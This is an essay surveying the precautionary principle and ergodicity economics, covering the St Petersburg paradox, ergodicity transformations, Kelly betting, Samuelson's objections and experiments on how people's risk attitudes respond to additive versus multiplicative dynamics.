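In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Nassim Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a veto on ruin for public policy. They say society should not take an action suspected of threatening severe worldwide harm unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. They reserve this rule for ruin that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis elsewhere.

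They argue partly from repetition. A one-in-10,000 risk of ruin may seem reasonable, but anyone who accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is about 63%, and after 100,000 it is over 99.99%. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. This is a good argument against a policy of always accepting such risks, but a much weaker one against accepting a few. A society that took the same risk a hundred times and then stopped would face a total risk of about 1%.

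They also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever, while any gain is finite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no benefit could make up for it. A commenter on a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) objects that the total utility of everyone who will ever live is finite, so ruin prevents further gains instead of causing an infinite loss, and cost-benefit analysis applies as usual. Another commenter doubts that an innovation's benefits must be finite if its harms can be infinite. If a permanent harm is infinite because it never ends, a permanent improvement should be infinite too.

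Sandberg and Manheim offer a way to give ruin priority without infinities. Someone who would never swap a banana for any number of blueberries can value one banana at one more than the greatest number of blueberries the galaxy could hold, rather than infinitely. In the same way, a large enough finite value for ruin can make it worse than the loss of any possible gain. But if that value is finite, some risk of ruin is small enough to accept, which Taleb and colleagues deny.

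Gelman is broadly sympathetic to Taleb. He distrusts talk of a "burden of proof", but thinks it makes sense to treat risks that would affect everyone at once differently from risks like car crashes, which mostly affect people separately.

Taleb and colleagues reject the common complaint that nobody could cross a road under a rule like Taleb's, because a pedestrian's death doesn't spread to other people and every individual life ends anyway. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because its accidents stay local, but not genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed with wild plants. They also treat the ordinary variations of nature as having practically no chance of causing ruin, since the Earth has survived trillions of them. These exemptions make the rule usable, but partly by rounding some very small probabilities down to zero, much as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714.

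The rule is harder to apply when doing nothing is also dangerous. According to a 2014 commentary in Project Syndicate, the precautionary principle would have us prevent disasters such as asteroids, pandemics, wars and volcanic eruptions at any cost, but we can't prevent them all. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, Alan Forrester follows the physicist David Deutsch in arguing that our existing knowledge may contain mistakes that could destroy civilisation, and that avoiding innovation isn't safe because we can correct them only by developing new ideas. Forrester also mentions the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's population centuries before genetic engineering existed.

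Taleb and colleagues prefer to remove the cause of a threat, because new interventions may bring systemic risks. That advice is sensible for pollution but of little use against an asteroid. If building a defence and going without one both carry some chance of ruin, we have to judge which chance is larger, and we can't do that with a rule that forbids any chance of ruin.

Even people who accept the principle tend to make exceptions. In a 2014 post on the sceptics' site The NESS, the writer would go ahead with a hypothetical experiment that had a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. The writer sets such contrived cases aside and agrees that we should have essentially no tolerance for risks to civilisation. Anyone who holds both views gives ruin a very large but finite weight.

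## How much depends on the assumed dynamic?

The method's results depend almost entirely on the assumed dynamic. If each round of the St Petersburg game adds to a player's wealth, time averaging, like the ordinary expectation, puts no limit on the price of a ticket. If each round multiplies the player's wealth, the limit is a few dollars. If wealth grows faster than exponentially, the method evaluates gambles with a bounded function, although Peters and Gell-Mann wanted to show that decision theory doesn't need one.

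### From a dynamic to a function

Peters and Gell-Mann worked out the additive and multiplicative cases. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Peters and Adamou extend the method to many other dynamics. Their starting criterion, which doesn't involve utility, is to choose the process whose probability of leaving you richer than the alternative approaches one as time passes.

Time-average evaluation compares gambles using an ergodicity transformation, an increasing function v of wealth whose average growth rate is the same along one path over time as across parallel copies of the process. The process with the higher growth rate of v ends up with more wealth in the long run. Because this rate equals the expected change in v per unit of time, choosing the faster-growing process is the same as maximising expected utility with v as the utility function.

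They describe wealth x by the equation

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW

Over a short time dt, wealth drifts by a(x) dt and also receives a random shock. The shock dW averages zero, and b(x) sets its size for someone with wealth x. The aim is to find a v with constant drift α and constant noise β, so that

dv = α dt + β dW

A standard result called Itô's lemma gives the drift of v as av′ + ½b²v″ and its noise as bv′, where v′ is the slope of v and v″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The term with v″ appears because gains and losses of equal size don't cancel on a curve. Setting the noise equal to β gives

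v′ = β/b

The function is therefore steep where shocks to wealth are small and flat where they are large, which makes every shock the same size when we measure it in v. Putting this slope into the drift gives Peters and Adamou's consistency condition:

a = b(α/β + b′/2)

A dynamic has a transformation of this kind if and only if it meets the condition. Only the zero and the unit of the transformation's scale are arbitrary.

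If shocks are the same size at every level of wealth, b is constant, so v is a straight line. The condition then requires a constant drift, which gives the additive dynamic. If shocks are proportional to wealth, b = σx and the slope of v is proportional to 1/x, so v is a logarithm. The condition then requires a drift μx, proportional to wealth, and ln x grows at the rate μ − σ²/2. An investment with an expected growth of 5% a year and a volatility σ of 20% therefore grows at 3% a year in the long run. With a volatility of 40%, it shrinks by 3% a year, although its expected growth is still 5%.

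Peters and Adamou can also work backwards from almost any smooth, increasing utility function to a dynamic under which maximising expected utility is the best long-run policy. Cramer's square-root function suits wealth whose shocks grow with the square root of its size. Even a risk-loving exponential function has a matching dynamic. It suits wealth whose fluctuations shrink as the wealth grows, because a person who gets rich then tends to stay rich.

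So the mapping by itself rules out very few utility functions, and someone has to justify the dynamic on other grounds. Peters and Adamou see this as an advantage over ordinary utility theory, because a person's economic circumstances can be inspected. If they change, their theory predicts a particular change in how the person treats risk.

Many people have both a wage and some capital, though, and their wealth can fail the condition. If someone earns a steady wage c and keeps their savings in shares, their wealth x has a drift of c + μx and noise of σx. With that noise, the condition only allows a drift proportional to x, so no exact transformation exists. If the shares grow in the long run, the wage becomes negligible next to the savings, and the logarithm is good enough. If the shares would shrink on their own, the wage keeps the savings fluctuating around some level, and their long-run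 growth rate is zero whichever such shares the person picks.

### The St Petersburg game with fixed prizes

Under the additive rule of Peters and Gell-Mann, a player can buy the same St Petersburg ticket at the same dollar price as often as they like, and can borrow without limit. A ticket is then worth the player's average winnings per round over a long time. That average settles to a fixed number for most gambles, but it keeps growing in the St Petersburg game.

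A typical run of 1,024 rounds shows why. About 512 rounds pay $1, 256 pay $2, 128 pay $4, and so on down to a single round that pays $512. Each of these ten groups brings in $512, so the total is $5,120, or $5 a round. Doubling the number of rounds typically adds one more group and raises the average by 50 cents. The average after N rounds is therefore about half the base-2 logarithm of N, which is about $10 after a million rounds and about $20 after a trillion.

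The mathematician William Feller proved in 1945 that this pattern holds. If S is the player's total winnings after N rounds, then

S/(N log₂ N) → 1/2 in probability

(If payouts start at $2, the limit is 1.) "In probability" means that the chance of the ratio differing from 1/2 by more than any given amount shrinks to zero as N grows. The ratio never converges along a single path, because every so often one huge prize lifts it far above 1/2.

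Feller's result suggests a sensible ticket price for someone who knows in advance how many rounds they will play. For a million rounds, it is about $10. But a time average is taken in the limit of endless play, where the average winnings are infinite, so a player will eventually come out ahead whether a ticket costs $20 or $1,000. At $20, this typically takes hundreds of billions of rounds, or thousands of years at one game a second, with debts of at least tens of billions of dollars along the way.

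Additive repetition therefore does not resolve the St Petersburg paradox. Strictly speaking, Peters and Adamou's mapping doesn't apply here, because it requires a finite growth rate. The earlier price of $5.97 for a player with $1,000 depended on the assumption that gambles multiply wealth.

Peters and Gell-Mann could reply that the additive rule is unrealistic because nobody can borrow without limit. That is a good reason to reject the rule for this game, but it depends on a claim about banks and borrowers that the mathematics of averages can't establish.

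### A ceiling from explosive growth

Economists often use a family of utility functions called *isoelastic*, which Peters and Adamou also fit into their scheme:

v(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

η (eta) usually measures a person's aversion to risk. In Peters and Adamou's interpretation, it describes how shocks to wealth scale with wealth x, with their size proportional to x^η. The function is a straight line at η = 0 and becomes the logarithm as η approaches 1. When η is above 1, the function has an upper bound of 1/(η − 1).

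The table applies four members of the family to the St Petersburg game. The last column gives the highest price worth paying if the player has $1,000 and later rounds follow the matching dynamic.

| η | Size of shocks | Function, up to scale | Ceiling? | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | x | no | no limit |
| 1/2 | proportional to √x | √x | no | $6.96 |
| 1 | proportional to x | ln x | no | $5.97 |
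| 2 | proportional to x² | 1 − 1/x | yes | $5.26 |

For the ordinary game, whether η is zero matters a great deal, but its exact value otherwise does not matter very much. The ceiling lowers the logarithmic price by only 71 cents.

The assumed dynamic matters far more in Menger's game. Under the logarithm, a free ticket is better than any sure sum, which was Varma's strongest objection to Peters. Under 1 − 1/x, a free ticket is worth as much as multiplying your wealth by about 13.8, which for a player with $10,000 is a sure gain of about $128,000. Time averaging would therefore avoid Varma's objection if someone's wealth really followed the dynamic with η = 2.

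Peters and Adamou mention the ceiling only in passing and don't connect it with the dispute over bounded utility. The connection is a derivation from their published formulas. With η = 2 and no noise, their dynamic reduces to

dx/dt = αx²

The percentage growth rate is αx, so wealth grows faster the larger it gets. Starting from x₀, the solution is

x(t) = x₀/(1 − αx₀t)

which becomes infinite at time 1/(αx₀). Suppose wealth starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year:

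| Year | Wealth | Growth rate per year | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 0.5 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 0.75 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% | 0.875 |
| 49.95 | 1,000 | 2,000% | 0.999 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

The last column rises by exactly 0.02 a year, as an ergodicity transformation for this dynamic should. The dynamic is explosive growth of the kind Jones calls a singularity, and its transformation is bounded.

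Peters and Gell-Mann's method can itself produce a bounded utility function, with no appeal to Menger or to anybody's psychology, if the state variable grows fast enough. They call the requirement of a bounded utility function "both unnecessary and detrimental", and they are right that their method doesn't impose a bound on everyone.

This result is seriously limited because a function with a ceiling can't rise at a constant rate forever. In the example, it reaches 1 in year 50, and after that there is no wealth left to average over. Adding noise doesn't help, because a random walk with an upward drift is certain to reach any given height eventually, and the expected time to reach 1 is still 50 years.

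Peters and Adamou say that suitable boundary conditions can deal with any bounds on the function. Their worked example is the exponential function, which has a floor, and they keep only the paths that never touch that floor. This works well when the drift is upward, because many paths move away from the floor. With a ceiling and an upward drift, the same procedure leaves no paths, because all of them eventually reach the ceiling.

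The infinite-time average is therefore useless past the blow-up, so the usual reason for trusting the function no longer applies. A weaker reason is that, under this dynamic, doubling α halves the expected wait until the blow-up, so maximising the expected change in 1 − 1/x means reaching it as soon as possible. A person might want that, but it's a different goal from long-run growth. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some other dynamic must take over before year 50, and a gamble's long-run value depends on that dynamic.

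### Gambles that share no scale

If every dynamic has its own function, gambles with different dynamics get scores in different units. Critics of the method compare two gambles. One offers an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, and repeats additively. The other offers a 99% chance of multiplying your money by 100 and a 1% chance of losing a millionth of it, and repeats multiplicatively. The first scores 50 cents a round, and the second scores about 4.56 a round in units of log wealth. The method has no way to convert between these units, so the critics conclude that it can't rank the gambles, although almost anyone would take the second.

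This is right about the growth rates, but Peters and Adamou can still appeal to their original criterion. The second gamble grows exponentially and the first only linearly, so the second is practically certain to leave you richer in the end. But the same reasoning implies that any exponential growth, however slow, is better than any fixed income. For example, $100 growing at 0.001% a year would be better than an income of $1 million a year, because after about 2.4 million years it would be worth more than all the income received.

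Gambles that mix multiplicative and additive changes are harder to evaluate. Suppose that in each round you have an even chance of doubling your money or losing $1. The expected change in dollars and the expected change in their logarithm both depend on how much you have, so neither function is ergodic. The critics offer a proof that no useful function could work for all gambles of this type, but it isn't fully convincing because it relies partly on negative wealth, where "doubling your money" means doubling a debt.

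A player who starts with $1 has about a 70% chance of going broke, while one who starts with $10 has about a 0.2% chance. Everyone who survives ends up so rich that the lost dollars stop mattering, and their wealth then grows by about 41% a round. The time average therefore has two possible outcomes, ruin or 41% growth, and the starting sum determines how likely each one is. Deciding whether to play requires weighing these outcomes against each other, but a time average along a single path provides no way to do this because each path contains only one of them.

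The critics also point out that too many functions are ergodic. A function that equals zero whatever your wealth has the same average over time as over parallel copies, so it meets Peters and Gell-Mann's 2014 definition but is useless for making decisions. This objection works against that definition but not against the newer paper, in which Peters and Adamou require a function that increases with wealth and derive the formula for v′ by requiring the function's steps to follow the same distribution in every period. Together these requirements leave only one function for each dynamic, apart from the choice of zero and unit. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) gives the conditions that a person's choices must meet for a unique ergodic transformation to represent them.

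Even within a multiplicative dynamic, people disagree about the right function. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) considers investments in which the amount of market activity between decisions is random. The logarithm turns compound growth into a simple average when that amount is fixed, but averaging over the possible random amounts gives a different function. However, this is an average over parallel scenarios, which Peters objects to. Along one investor's path, the logarithm of wealth still grows at a steady rate if the periods are independent and have a finite average length.

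Ford, who wrote the earlier critique with Kay, doubts that the dynamic is a fact about the gamble. Any finite series of multiplicative gambles can also be described as one gamble. Two rounds of the 1.5/0.6 coin, for example, amount to a single bet that turns $100 into $225, $90 or $36. Someone who uses the logarithm for repeated gambles and the plain expectation for single ones would reject the two rounds but accept the single bet, even though the possible results are the same. Peters and Gell-Mann avoid this contradiction by declining to judge gambles that happen only once, so Ford's point mainly affects people who combine the two rules.

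A person who changes functions when the dynamic changes may also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Peters and Adamou accept that such a person would be irrational under standard theory, because the person values the same gamble differently in different settings. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, defends ergodicity economics, Peters's programme, by arguing that people can drop independence without becoming irrational or open to exploitation.

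A coin toss that you will repeat for fixed stakes leads to a different future from one that you will repeat for a share of your wealth. If we count that future as part of the outcome, we can consistently value the two tosses differently. But the method then no longer compares simple gambles over money, which were the subject of the original dispute.

### Do people adjust to the dynamic?

Peters's theory predicts that the same person will act as if they had a linear utility function (η = 0) under an additive dynamic and a logarithmic one (η = 1) under a multiplicative dynamic. If people have stable utility functions, as economists usually assume, η should be the same in both.

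Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) ran the first direct test in Copenhagen, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They studied 18 people on two days. Each day, participants received 1,000 kroner (about $155) and watched a long series of abstract images change this sum. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner, and on the other each image multiplied the sum by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. Nobody told the participants about the difference. They then chose between two pairs of images 312 times a day, knowing that a fair coin would decide which image in the chosen pair counted.

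All 18 participants became more averse to risk on the multiplicative day. Their η rose by 1.001 on average (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17), and the theory predicts a rise of exactly 1. The most likely values of η were about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day.

The raw choices fit the theory less well. Linear and logarithmic utility favor different options in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those 25, participants chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day. They therefore showed no clear preference for the linear option on the additive day, although the theory predicts one.

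Critics, including Doctor, Wakker and Wang (*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, 2020) and Ford and Kay, thought the two days might have differed in more than the dynamic. Participants didn't see the results of their choices, so they had to guess how much money they had. The experimenters also kept wealth between 0 and 5,000 kroner while participants were learning the images, which meant discarding more of the lucky runs on the multiplicative day. Only ten of the choices affected the final payment.

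Researchers in Brussels ran a simpler experiment, in which people chose between two bets with or without time pressure. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, found that people under time pressure were more likely to choose the bet with the higher growth rate when the dynamic was multiplicative, but that time pressure made no difference when it was additive. Vanhoyweghen, in *The Brussels experiment*, takes this to mean that intuition follows long-run growth and that analysis can lead people astray. But a general theory of how people handle risk should also apply to those who have time to think.

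The largest test so far is a replication of the Copenhagen study with a new design. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, preregistered their methods and analysed data from 58 participants. This time, participants could see their wealth on the screen throughout, each choice changed it immediately, and the final payment was proportional to it. Each session had 160 choices, with 2.2 seconds for each.

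One possible choice in the multiplicative session was between an option that multiplies wealth by 0.427 or 2.164 and one that multiplies it by 0.841 or 1.184. The first raises expected wealth by about 30% and the second by about 1%. But in the long run, the first loses nearly 4% a round and the second only 0.2%. Someone who maximises the expected payment should therefore take the first, and someone who maximises growth should take the second.

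The group's η was about 0.10 in the additive session and 1.06 in the multiplicative session, and it rose for all 58 participants. The interval for the multiplicative session, 0.66 to 1.46, is wide enough to include utility functions with a ceiling. People who were more cautious than average in one session tended to be so in the other (a correlation of 0.44), but the dynamic had a much larger effect than these individual differences.

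The new design answers the main complaints about the first experiment, but the study isn't independent of the theory's supporters. Peters co-wrote it, as did Oliver Hulme, who also worked on the original study. Participants couldn't lose their own money, and the experimenters intervened when in-game wealth became very high or very low.

Skjold and colleagues also describe a betting game by Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey, in which players staked about 15% of their money on average, close to the growth-maximising 20% given by the Kelly criterion. But individual players varied widely, and without an additive version for comparison, the game can't show that they were responding to the dynamic.

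Experimenters have so far compared only additive and multiplicative dynamics. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) sets out a design for testing dynamics between these two, and examines whether someone who maximises growth would stand out within a reasonable time. The longer such an experiment lasts, the more likely that person is to be the richest participant, but in a short one luck can easily hide the difference.

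These experiments are good evidence that people's attitude to risk can change within minutes when the rules of a game change, which counts against the view that each person has one fixed utility function for money. But they don't show that maximising growth is rational, just as the popularity of lottery tickets doesn't show that buying them is rational. They also provide little evidence about the gambles behind the case for bounded utility, because every choice in the two Copenhagen experiments was between fair coin tosses, and no participant faced a tiny probability of an enormous prize.

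## Is long-run growth a good guide to a decision taken once?

Over many independent gambles, the person who maximises growth will almost surely end up richer than people who follow other rules. Peters and his co-authors treat this as a reason to call growth maximisation rational. Decades earlier, the economist Paul Samuelson had accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion, and his objection is still the main one. The case for growth is weaker still for a decision taken once, because a single gamble that doesn't ruin the person has no effect on their average growth rate over unlimited time.

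### One life and no shared winnings

A person can't collect winnings from parallel copies of themselves who had better luck. Peters and Gell-Mann therefore think a person has reason to care about an expectation only if they belong to a large group that pools its winnings or if the quantity is ergodic. Neither condition gives a lone gambler a reason to care about expected dollars when each bet multiplies their wealth by a random factor.

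The growth rule also comes with a long-run guarantee, which Ziemba (2016) quotes from Harry Markowitz in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. Suppose two investors face the same independent opportunities in every round, and the first investor's portfolio has the higher expected logarithm. Then, with probability one, the first investor eventually moves ahead and stays ahead forever.

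Doctor and colleagues reject the premise about parallel copies. They argue that any decision under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that won't happen, and that expected utility can be a sensible way to rank options even if nobody receives it. Frank Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage all justified expected utility by conditions on one person's preferences, without averaging over people or time. This seems right to me as a matter of logic, so the absence of parallel copies is an objection to maximising expected dollars but not to maximising expected utility.

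The lack of sharing also matters less to someone who cares about a total. Suppose a charity lets 10,000 equally rich farmers each play the 1.5/0.6 coin once, with separate tosses. Their combined wealth will very probably rise by between 4% and 6%, whether or not they share it. If one toss decides for everybody, the total rises by 50% or falls by 40%. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (Larry Samuelson, not Paul) draw the same distinction in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*. They find that maximising growth matches maximising utility when risks are individual, and matches choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when the risk is common to everyone.

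### A lunch bet on a hundred tosses

Paul Samuelson offered some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss: win $200 or lose $100. One refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please, but offered to take 100 such bets. In his short 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson asks whether this makes sense. The colleague needed only 34 wins out of 100 to come out ahead, and the chance of getting fewer is about one in 2,300.

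Samuelson proved that the two answers conflict if the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. He would want to stop before the last toss, whatever had happened so far. He would therefore prefer 99 tosses to 100, 98 to 99, and so on down to none. More tosses make a loss less likely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000.

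In his last footnote, Samuelson warns that his theorem doesn't cover people who would accept the single bet if they were richer, and that they may reasonably accept a long series. A person with logarithmic utility accepts even the single bet if they have more than $200. To refuse it at every level of wealth, someone who values extra dollars less as they get richer must value a dollar at most half as much each time their wealth rises by $300, so their utility function is bounded, as in Rabin's theorem. Samuelson's proof therefore doesn't show that growth maximisers contradict themselves, but it does refute the idea that enough repetition makes any favourable bet worth taking.

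Perhaps the colleague was following a different rule, to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Samuelson shows that this rule can rank options in a circle. Let X be a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100. Let Y be doing nothing, and let Z be a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X beats Y 51% of the time and Y beats Z 51% of the time, but if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time.

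Peters and Adamou's starting criterion is stricter, because it requires the probability of being ahead to approach one. Its rankings can't be circular, because if A is practically certain to end up ahead of B, and B ahead of C, then A is practically certain to end up ahead of C. But it ranks options only in the limit. Samuelson points to the St Petersburg game, where repeated play eventually wins at any ticket price, so near-certainty of winning in the end is not enough to make a price sensible.

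He thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. These have the same $50 expected gain and $100 maximum loss as the original toss, but the chance of losing money overall is one in 2,300. Similarly, a company that insures more ships takes on more total risk, and its owners become safer only if more of them share that risk.

### Ahead in the end, but not better on any date

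Samuelson knew that a gamble with a high average return can still lose money over repeated rounds. The teaching site Fight Finance gives an example from his 1971 work in which each dollar becomes $2.70 or 30 cents with equal probability. The average gain is 50% a round, but a win and a loss together turn $100 into $81.

Samuelson also accepted the long-run guarantee. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), he conceded that someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one". But he had different tastes for risk and saw no reason to give them up.

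Kelly's gambler, whose tips are right 60% of the time, shows what Samuelson meant. At even money, he maximises growth by staking 20% of his capital on each bet. Suppose a more cautious gambler with the same tips stakes 10%. Her utility is 1 − 1/x, where x is the multiple of her starting capital, so it has a ceiling of 1. (According to Ziemba, Samuelson's letters suggested that a function of this shape explains the data better than the logarithm.)

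After one bet with a 20% stake, x is 1.2 with probability 0.6 and 0.8 with probability 0.4. The expected value of 1/x is therefore

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1

which gives an expected utility of zero, the same as not betting. With a 10% stake, the expected value of 1/x is

0.6/1.1 + 0.4/0.9 = 98/99

The bets are independent, so these values multiply. After N bets, the first is still 1 and the second is (98/99)ᴺ.

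| Number of bets | Chance that the 20% stake is ahead | Expected 1 − 1/x, 20% stake | Expected 1 − 1/x, 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 70% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0 | 0.99996 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9999% | 0 | almost 1 |

For the cautious gambler, staking the growth-maximising 20% is never better than not betting, however many bets she makes, and staking 10% is always better than either. Yet a gambler who stakes 20% will almost certainly end up richer than she does.

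If she wins 60 of 100 bets, a 20% stake turns $100 into about $749 and a 10% stake turns it into about $450. But the larger stake has an 18% chance of leaving her with less than she started with, compared with 6% for the smaller one. Her chance of losing more than half her money is 9% with the larger stake and 2% with the smaller. Someone who will need the money after 100 bets can reasonably choose the smaller stake, as she does. Peters worries that people can use freely chosen utility functions to justify reckless behaviour, but she takes less risk than his rule would allow.

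Her reasons are much less convincing over 1,000 bets. About half of the expected value of 1/x for the larger stake then comes from runs with 500 or fewer wins. The chance of such a run is about one in 10 billion, and it would reduce $100 to less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. Her utility is bounded above but not below, so tiny probabilities of near-ruin dominate her decision. Samuelson, who wrote in 1963 that "epsilon ain't zero", would still have counted them.

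In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), Samuelson criticises the belief that, over a long enough series, maximising growth at each stage comes close to maximising expected utility, whatever the utility function. The cautious gambler is a counterexample, because her two stakes never converge.

*Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods* (Merton and Samuelson, first circulated as a working paper in 1972) describes a related mistake. After many rounds, the logarithm of wealth roughly follows a bell curve, and the mistake is to calculate expected utility from that curve. For 10,000 bets with a 20% stake, this gives the cautious gambler an expected utility of about 0.98, although the exact value is zero. The error arises because the curve fits well only near the middle, and her utility depends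 on the far end.

Ziemba, who supports Kelly's rule, grants that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct. He describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%, for a gambler who starts with $1,000. With Kelly's stakes, the median final wealth was about $17,000, but 130 runs made no profit and the worst ended with $18. With half those stakes, the median was about $8,000, 46 runs made no profit, and the worst ended with $145. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that Kelly's rule can need a very large number of plays to pull ahead when ventures are risky, but can do so after a moderate number when risk is low.

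### Half a cent for certain

Doctor, Wakker and Wang show how maximizing growth can conflict with good sense, using a choice between two three-round processes. One shrinks $10,000 to half a cent for certain. The other gives a 99.9% chance of $10 million and a 0.1% chance of nothing. Almost everyone would choose the second, but the first has the higher growth rate.

Part of this comes from the infinite penalty for ruin, so their supplementary paper gives a version in which wealth never reaches zero. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ with probability 0.0001. A lowers wealth by three powers of ten per round and B lowers it by an average of about 19, so the log criterion favours A. After three rounds, A has turned $10,000 into a thousandth of a cent, while B has a 99.97% chance of having turned it into $10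 million.

Peters (2020) answered this criticism in *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, also in Nature Physics. His theory allows two defences. The first is that a time average describes a long series, and three rounds are too few. If the game continues, B's disaster will probably occur within about 7,000 rounds and leave A ahead, though by then A will also be worth almost nothing. On this defence, the theory can't be used to judge the three-round choice. The second is to treat one cent as the smallest possible amount of wealth, which makes B the better process, but averaging over time doesn't imply any such minimum.

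### What do you live on in the meantime?

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that the theory has nothing to say about ordinary spending and saving. He starts with a problem it can solve, which is how to divide wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset has an expected return μ and volatility σ, and the safe one returns r, the growth-maximising share in the risky asset is (μ − r)/σ². Standard theory divides this by γ, the investor's aversion to risk:

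(μ − r)/(γσ²)

If a risky asset has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and a safe asset returns 2%, a growth maximiser borrows to put 150% of their wealth into the risky asset. An investor with relative risk aversion of γ = 3 puts in 50%. Under the growth rule, everyone holds the same share, whether they are 25 or about to retire.

Toda then considers someone who lives for three periods and must decide in each how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Economists have standard methods for this problem, but he doubts that growth maximisers do. Suppose you earn $60,000 in each of the first two periods and nothing in the third, and savings earn no interest. If each extra dollar of spending is worth less than the one before, and you are not impatient, you should spend $40,000 in each period. Someone who aimed only to maximise wealth would spend nothing and finish with $120,000.

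Doctor and colleagues make a similar point, noting that in real life people want to avoid sharp temporary falls in income and to spend more while raising children. A growth maximiser could set aside a fixed amount for living expenses and invest the rest for growth. But choosing that amount means deciding how much spending now is worth compared with spending later, which can't be worked out from a growth rate.

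The charge of pseudoscience goes too far. Toda says the theory isn't falsifiable, but he also calls the portfolio formula a testable implication, and the Copenhagen experiments tested a precise prediction about how people respond to a change of dynamic.

### The exchange in Econ Journal Watch

Ford and Kay argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that ergodicity economics is the older theory of growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. They also say that growth rules are always incompatible with expected utility theory.

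Hulme and colleagues reply that Ford and Kay wrongly took the theory to apply only when no measurable uncertainty remains. They say that uncertainty is large where their model operates, and that their theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility theory and have done well in experiments. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay answer that the reply misread their paper and that their criticism still stands.

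After 10,000 bets with a 20% stake, a gambler's average change in the logarithm of wealth is almost certain to be close to 0.02 per bet, but their final wealth is still extremely uncertain. Even among the middle two-thirds of gamblers by wealth, the richest have about 10¹⁷ times as much as the poorest. Gamblers can spend their wealth but not its growth rate, so they still need an attitude to risk even when the growth rate is nearly certain.

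Ford points out that two tosses of the 1.5/0.6 coin amount to a single gamble. So do 100 tosses, or all the gambles in a lifetime, if only the final wealth matters. Peters is right that a person lives only one path, but that path is a single draw from many possible ones, and it ends before the averages have fully settled.

### Which axiom does the growth rule give up?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* reports an objection from a 2019 paper by Kim. The objection is that Peters can't reject expected utility without rejecting at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and Kim can't tell which.

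The answer depends on the gambles. If they all follow the same multiplicative dynamic, have finitely many outcomes and never cause ruin, the log criterion ranks them exactly as logarithmic utility does, so it satisfies all four axioms.

When ruin is possible, the log criterion violates continuity. Continuity requires someone who prefers $150 to $100 and $100 to nothing to give up a sure $100 for a chance of $150 if the risk of ending up with nothing is small enough, but under the log criterion no risk is small enough. Comparisons between different dynamics can violate independence, as Peters and Adamou accept. If the theory doesn't apply to one-off gambles, it also violates completeness, which requires a ranking of any two gambles.

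Lawson offers axioms for the growth rule that resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but he defines a mixture of two options differently. His half-and-half mixture is a portfolio with half of each option, whereas theirs is a coin toss that decides which one you get.

Lawson's continuity condition conflicts with ranking ordinary compound growth by its long-run rate. Suppose three savings accounts pay 3%, 2% and 1% a year. The condition implies that some mixture of the first and third is worse than the second. But if you put one cent into the 3% account and $99.99 into the 1% account, the cent eventually outgrows the rest, and the long-run growth rate is 3%. The growth rule therefore prefers this mixture to $100 in the 2% account, although the mixture takes about 940 years to pull ahead. Lawson acknowledges that "life is pre-asymptotic", and suggests choosing the process that converges sooner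 when two have the same growth rate.

### How rare are one-shot gambles?

Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods give little insight into one-off gambles. They don't regard this as a serious limitation, because they think the idea of a one-shot gamble is "ill-conceived", since every gamble affects what you can do afterwards. For example, if you lose your house, you can't bet it again. The exception they mention is a coin toss after which the player, who doesn't believe in an afterlife, dies.

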